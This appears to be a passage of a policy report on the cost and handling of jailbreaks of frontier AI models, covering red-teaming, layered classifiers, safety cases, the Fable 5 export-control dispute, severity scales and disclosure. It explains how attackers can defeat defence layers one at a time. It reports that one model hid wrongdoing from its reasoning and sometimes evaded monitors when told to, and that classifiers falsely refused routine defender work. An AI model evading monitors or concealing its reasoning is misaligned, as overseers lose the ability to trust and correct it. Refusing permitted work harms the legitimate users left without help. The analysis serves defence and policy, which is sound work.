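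Red-teaming is probably cheap by comparison. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the 4,720 hours in the 2025 test would cost $472,000. The computing OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would cost about $700,000 at $1 per chip-hour.

Bounties pay for results instead of time, so they become less attractive to testers as safeguards improve. A $15,000 prize is worth about $560 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 27 hours to find, but only $150 an hour for one that takes 100. Neither figure counts the hours of testers who find nothing. A developer that strengthens its safeguards without raising the prize may see fewer reports partly because skilled testers have stopped trying. An external bounty programme for Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but both classifier tests involved much more effort.

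Delaying a model can cost more than any of this. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. A company that sells access to its best model loses revenue during such a delay and may lose customers to a competitor.

### Monitoring and vetted access

To monitor conversations after the fact, a developer has to store them, which some business customers don't want. VKTR reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability, even when customers reach them through another company's platform. A hospital or law firm might choose a weaker model to avoid this rule.

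Live monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that watches for unauthorised behaviour whenever the model uses tools, "with significant compute cost". It mainly targets models that misbehave by themselves, so it isn't strictly a jailbreak defence, but it draws on the same computing resources as one.

A developer can reduce false refusals by applying stricter rules only to accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from such accounts. This works only if the developer identifies the right accounts, and an attacker with a new account may look like any other user.

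Vetted access goes further, because the developer checks people before giving them the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it will keep blocking high-risk dual uses in Fable 5 until it can better limit them to "known good actors". According to SC Media, about 200 organisations had access to Claude Mythos before Fable 5's release. OpenAI is opening Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first and then to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Anthropic has since introduced a similar programme for life scientists.

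Vetting users helps distinguish penetration testers from criminals, who can send identical requests. However, it takes staff time, excludes legitimate users who have no institution to vouch for them, and gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argues that restricted access and high prices have widened the gap between organisations that can afford advanced security tools and those that can't.

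Checking who is allowed to use a model can be hard. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### When layers multiply an attacker's cost

Developers combine these defences in the hope that an attacker who gets past one will fail at another. How much an extra layer helps depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes:

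chance of passing both layers = chance of passing A × chance of passing B after passing A

Suppose a defence has two layers, A and B, and one jailbreak attempt in ten gets past each layer when tested alone. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in 100 gets past both, and the attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of 10. But if half of the attempts that pass A also pass B, one in 20 succeeds and the attacker needs 20 on average. If the same attempts pass both, the attacker needs 10 on average, the same as with one layer.

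Defence layers of different kinds are more likely to fail independently. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifier scores on red-teaming exchanges. The probe's scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe had learned different signals from the classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

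Layers from the same developer can still share a weakness. If the constitution leaves out a dangerous topic, for example, every classifier trained on it may miss that topic.

An attacker may also be able to break the layers one at a time. If they can tell which layer stopped an attempt, they might spend about 10 attempts finding a way past the first and another 10 on the second, then combine the two methods. They would then need about 20 attempts instead of 100, provided the methods still work together. UK AISI's testers had this kind of information when they attacked GPT-5.6, while outsiders usually have to guess.

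Hiding the safeguards makes such guessing harder but can make users trust the developer less. Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help with training frontier models. After a backlash, Anthropic began telling them when it switched to a weaker model. In an explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that hidden safeguards can be narrower because they are harder to work around. It expected the visible ones to produce more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

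### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has a minimum standard for all developers. Under its first version, no known or easily found jailbreak built from techniques on its list should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

To help developers meet it, Timm and colleagues recommend filtering requests and answers separately, using filters that can read common codes and text in images and that take earlier messages into account. They also recommend monitoring the model's activations and private reasoning, training it to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing it against combinations of jailbreak techniques.

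A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but if it fails, an attacker can break it in a way its developer could have prevented. The standard is therefore better for identifying negligence than for deciding when a developer has done enough.

Monitoring a model's reasoning, one of the recommended layers, may be getting less effective. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A developer that relies heavily on reading a model's reasoning may need to replace that protection as models improve.

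The standard is also easier to meet now than it would have been in 2024, because developers can copy published designs. They still have to train classifiers for their own models and find the classifiers' weaknesses.

### Why a fixed budget loses ground

Above that floor, a developer can try to make attacks unprofitable by raising the cost of finding a jailbreak, shortening the time a jailbreak works, or keeping the most valuable capabilities away from unvetted users. Under the break-even condition described earlier, doubling the cost of finding a jailbreak has the same effect as halving the number of tasks an attacker can complete with it. The developer should choose whichever has fewer drawbacks. Often that will be detecting jailbreaks faster, because making them twice as hard to find may mean blocking many more harmless requests.

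None of these measures will stay sufficient if models keep becoming more useful to attackers. In the invented example below, the value of a jailbreak doubles every year while the defence budget stays the same. The last two columns assume that the price of a given amount of defence halves every year.

| Year | Value of a jailbreak to an attacker | Cost to jailbreak, constant prices | Cost to jailbreak, falling prices | Cost to jailbreak, falling prices and diminishing returns |
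|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $80,000 | $15,000 | $120,000 | $42,000 |

At constant prices, the attack becomes profitable within a year. If prices halve and doubling the defence doubles the cost of a jailbreak, the developer stays ahead without spending more. But the experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest that returns may diminish, at least for training against attacks. The last column shows the case where doubling the attacker's cost takes four times as much defence. The developer then falls behind in the second year, and the price of defence would have to fall by three quarters every year for the developer to keep up.

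The 29-fold saving from Constitutional Classifiers applies only to computing. A developer can't use it to get 29 times as much protection, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests however little computing the classifier needs. Now that screening adds only about 1% to computing costs, false refusals and the need for skilled staff probably limit defence more than computing does. Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 fits this, because the company already knew how to screen traffic with little computing but still needed twice the staff and a much wider margin.

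Extra defence stops helping once attackers would rather use a weaker model, so a developer has most reason to spend heavily on defence in areas where its model is furthest ahead and misuse would do the most damage. Vetted access also makes most sense in these areas, since excluded users can still use the model for everything else.

### From attack effort to acceptable risk

In a safety case, the developer tries to decide whether to release a model. It estimates how many people will try to misuse the model, how many of them will get past the safeguards, and how likely each of those is to cause harm that they couldn't have caused without the model. It then compares the resulting estimate of harm with a limit set in advance.

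Suppose 1,000 people a year seek help with a weapon and the safeguards stop 990 of them. If each of the remaining ten has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack because of the model's help, the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. (All of these numbers are invented, and real estimates would be far less certain.)

Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on jailbreaks to reduce a model's capability. In this example, assuming that jailbroken answers are only half as useful would reduce the risk to one attack in 200 years. If the developer's limit were one in 150 years, the model would meet it only under that assumption. Without the assumption, the developer would need better safeguards or would have to hold the model back.

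The estimate of how many people get through is just as fragile because it depends on how hard attackers try. A single success rate therefore isn't enough. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI varied the number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood all of them. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of working, an attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts and an 86% chance in 1,000.

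How much defence is enough also depends on how attackers search. Human red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the 2026 classifier system in 1,736 hours, a result that a safety case based on human red-teaming could have cited. But in tests by Zhu and colleagues, UK AISI's automated technique nearly always got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. A developer that expects capable attackers has to include automated searches in its tests and show that it would notice the accounts sending the queries.

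The 1,000 people in the example don't succeed or fail independently, because if one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, all of them can use it. If it kept working for a year, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.01 to 1. If the developer blocked it after a week, and attempts were spread evenly over the year, that week would add about 0.02, which is still twice the risk from the rest of the year. The safety case therefore depends as much on how quickly the developer can respond as on how rarely its safeguards fail.

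## What happens after a jailbreak is found

After someone finds a jailbreak, the developer has to learn about it, judge how serious it is, change the safeguards and check that the change works. Somebody also has to decide who else can be told. Developers publish little about how long these steps take, so most of the evidence comes from a few cases. The best documented case involves Claude Fable 5, which the US government placed under export controls three days after its release.

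### From report to repair

Developers find some jailbreaks themselves. In 2025, Anthropic described using offline classifiers, more powerful than the ones that run during a conversation, to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. An offline check can be slower and more thorough, but by the time it finds something, the user already has the answer. Hired testers, bounty participants and people who write in on their own report other jailbreaks.

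The developer then grades the severity of the reported jailbreak to decide how urgently to act. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It set no deadlines for less serious cases.

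The quickest responses are to suspend the accounts involved or make an existing classifier stricter. Training a classifier to recognise the new method takes longer because it requires examples, though a developer that uses Constitutional Classifiers can edit their written rules and generate examples from them. Changing the model's safety training usually takes even longer, because the developer has to check that the model still performs well on other tasks.

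A retest has to cover harmless requests as well as the jailbreak, since a developer can stop any jailbreak by blocking almost everything. Outside testers can check the developer's work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair.

The few known response times vary widely. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready in less than three weeks. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and by August 2026 had received only an automated reply, as he and Gleave recount in their essay on disclosure. They want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, information that policymakers and the public currently lack.

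### Whether a repair stops the variants

Blocking one prompt achieves little if the attacker can get through by rewording it. Google has cited this kind of difficulty as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples.

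*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024), a paper from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested defences that learn from newly found jailbreaks. Each defence learned from one example of each attack strategy and many similar attacks that a language model generated from it. The best defence, a retrained input classifier, cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on related attacks that differed more from the examples.

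The difference between those two numbers matters to an attacker who can retry. Suppose an attack worked 48% of the time before the repair. A 240-fold cut would leave it working 0.2% of the time, or once in 500 attempts. A 15-fold cut would leave 3.2%, or about once in 31. The repair therefore also reduces the success of attacks that differ from the examples, but an attacker who changes the method enough can still get through fairly soon.

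The GPT-5.6 testing described earlier supports the same conclusion, because UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse after OpenAI's fixes. Either the fixes didn't cover close variants or the testers switched to different methods. In both cases, skilled people with inside information could still find new jailbreaks within a few hours after the known ones were fixed.

Training a classifier on examples of a jailbreak helps least when the harmful and harmless versions of a request look the same, because the classifier can't block one without blocking the other. The Fable 5 jailbreak was of this kind.

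### How the government came to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past some of the model's cyber safeguards.

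Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, the normal first step in disclosure. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, citing two sources familiar with Amazon, that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

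Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow.

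Anthropic received the formal order just after 5 p.m. in an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government also treats giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

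### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's hacking abilities. He wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass giving access to such a weapon could hardly be minor.

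This argument has some merit. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. Amazon's results were modest, but they came from the first days of testing, and a method that produces minor results may produce more serious ones once someone develops it. An official told Axios that the government saw no comparable threat from other companies' models because none of them exceeded Mythos's level.

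The government has not published the risk assessment behind the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." He pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the decision, and said the rules didn't require them to.

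The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of having used it, though it was unclear what evidence there was (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report of an earlier source of mistrust. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

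### Anthropic's answer and the open letter

Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested models much less capable than Fable 5 and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. For the one vulnerability that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, all eight models tested produced the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also complained on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

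Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, backed the technical part of this. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used software with known or deliberately planted flaws, made the kind of request that defenders make every day, and then done several steps by hand. She didn't consider this a bypass of the guardrails, and warned that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at defence.

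On 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked the government to lift the controls. Their open letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media, had more than 40 signatories by that evening. It argued that the order took the best models away from defenders while attackers could get the same results elsewhere. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that Fable 5 couldn't find every security bug in the Linux kernel if given all of its code, and that Amazon wasn't claiming it could.

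Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) lists the letter's four requests for future government action: that regulators consult industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly with time for companies to fix problems, and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

The signatories knew better than most what defenders would lose, but by Moussouris's account they hadn't read Amazon's paper when they signed. The claim that weaker models matched the results therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's own tests. The government or Amazon could easily contradict the eight-model comparison if it were wrong, and neither has done so publicly. But the comparison doesn't fully answer Sacks, because it shows that what Amazon obtained was harmless without showing how much more the same method could have obtained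 with further work.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people merely use over the internet.

### The repair and what it cost

Talks in Washington stalled on 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. According to a letter from Lutnick that DW describes, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised government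 testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. By Anthropic's account, the CAISI researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no such figure for variants of the technique. If a classifier stopped each variant 90% of the time, an attacker who tried ten of them would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts were independent.

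The classifier caused more false refusals in routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. When it blocks a defender's request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this leaves the organisations that most need help worse protected, since few of them will ever qualify for Mythos. She also thinks other US developers now feel pressure to make their guardrails oversensitive to avoid similar treatment.

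Anthropic's own evidence suggests that the repair's benefit was small. Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Fable 5 refuses, could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report, so an attacker can still get the same help. The repair improved security only if the technique could have been extended to targets too hard for Opus 4.8, and nobody has published evidence that it could.

The episode also changed the incentives to report. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make AI companies less open with the government. A researcher who finds a minor flaw may now wonder whether reporting it to the developer could get the product pulled from the market. But shortly afterwards Anthropic opened a much better reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to the pressure it was under.

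An executive order issued on 2 June, a week before the release, had asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before launch. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model if they don't provide that access. Someone familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

### A scale for severity

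Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a standard score. Anthropic drafted a similar system for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

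A grader adds up the jailbreak's scores on the four criteria introduced earlier: capability gain (or uplift), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The score for capability gain falls if the model's output mixes good and bad answers and only an expert could tell them apart. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill an attacker needs with language models, not with hacking. A public jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

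The total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise the level if they think the formula understates the risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when graders might raise it: the output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the technique; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

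A jailbreak's severity falls as other tools become able to do what it makes possible. In the Log4Shell example described earlier, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0 once every scanner can detect the flaw. Severity can also rise, for instance if someone publishes the technique or if it still works on a more capable successor model. A developer would therefore have to regrade old jailbreaks from time to time.

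If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated only informational. The government's concern about where the technique might lead would affect the rating only if a grader used their discretion to raise it. Both sides can use the scale's terms to describe their disagreement, but the scale doesn't resolve it.

Two features of the score could make safeguards look better than they are. Capability gain depends partly on what other companies' models will do, so a jailbreak of one developer's model scores lower if competitors' safeguards are weak. The score also depends on discoverability, so a universal jailbreak that is kept confidential can score lower than the same one posted online. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because a public jailbreak is more urgent, but it makes the score a poor guide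 to how well a model resists someone who finds the technique independently.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*), which closely match the first three of Anthropic's criteria. A common system would let outsiders compare reports from different companies, although it would still matter who assigns the scores. Anthropic's draft can't allow such comparisons unless competitors adopt it.

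### The dispute over disclosure

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw traditionally tells the company, keeps quiet for a few months while it prepares a fix, and then publishes. AI developers have mostly not adopted this arrangement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 survey found the following.

| Developer and type of jailbreak | How an outsider can report it | What the outsider may disclose |
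|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, by acceptance only | Nothing without consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone, unpaid | Findings, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |
| Google | Feedback and legal forms in the product | No agreement, but no promise of action |
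| SpaceXAI | An email address | No agreement, but no promise of action |

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak for chemical weapons questions is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and the answers it produced remain dangerous afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the agreements last indefinitely and cover far more than prompts and harmful answers. A participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn that competitor, and the agreements also restrict telling governments. They conclude that the terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

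Some secrecy after a repair is defensible. The evidence on variants suggests that a blocked jailbreak can still help an attacker find the next one, and it may work unchanged on another company's model. These are reasons to withhold the technique, but not to hide that a universal jailbreak existed, which harm area it affected or how long the repair took. Publishing those facts would help policymakers and give attackers very little.

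Researchers outside the bounty programmes break the developers' usage rules when they test for harmful answers, and the legal protections that companies offer to security researchers often exclude jailbreaks. Even well-connected testers have limited influence. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. In his experience, the developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

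Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known danger could help prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but they give no case in which a developer ignored a jailbreak for that reason. Poor reporting channels are a risk for developers too. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious finder may sell it on a black market.

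### Claims that nobody can check

Claims of a universal jailbreak are hard to assess when the researchers won't publish it. For example, Barton-Cooper says his report to SpaceXAI included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. His claim has some credibility because he is a named researcher describing his own work, but neither the company nor an independent tester has confirmed the finding.

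The public claim that a hacker had "liberated" Fable 5 is weaker, because Anthropic denied it. Its spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method had got the model to continue despite its own refusals, a familiar weakness of language models. The company said the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse were still working. It defines a real jailbreak as one that gets past those classifiers and provides meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. That standard is reasonable, but it means Anthropic decides which reports about its own model count as jailbreaks.

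The evidence for other universal jailbreaks is stronger because the developer itself reported them, so readers can accept that they existed without seeing the prompts. OpenAI's system card describes the ones UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in a footnote that outside experts had broken their 2026 classifier system.

### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Confidentiality agreements should let researchers tell governments and other affected companies about a jailbreak, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers should publish their grading rules, preferably with an appeal to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover every major kind of harm. Companies should routinely share jailbreaks and fixes with one another, which an agreement through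 the Frontier Model Forum already permits.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited time to fix their models. The researcher could then publish with credit and receive a bounty funded jointly by the developers. The clearing house could also confirm that a jailbreak is real without anyone having to publish it.

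The template for coordinating jailbreak reports is CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, but it works only if developers choose to respond. The White House launched a federal clearing house the same month. According to Moussouris, the clearing house handles flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it could receive vulnerabilities that a jailbroken model finds, but it isn't designed to handle the jailbreaks themselves.

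A jailbreak clearing house would face difficulties that CERT/CC doesn't. Its files would hold working ways to get weapons help from several companies' models, which would make it a valuable target for spies and thieves. It would need specialists with access to restricted knowledge to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is accurate. It would also have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed, which is harder than confirming a software patch because close variants may still work. For an open-weight model, there would be no complete fix to wait for, since nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.
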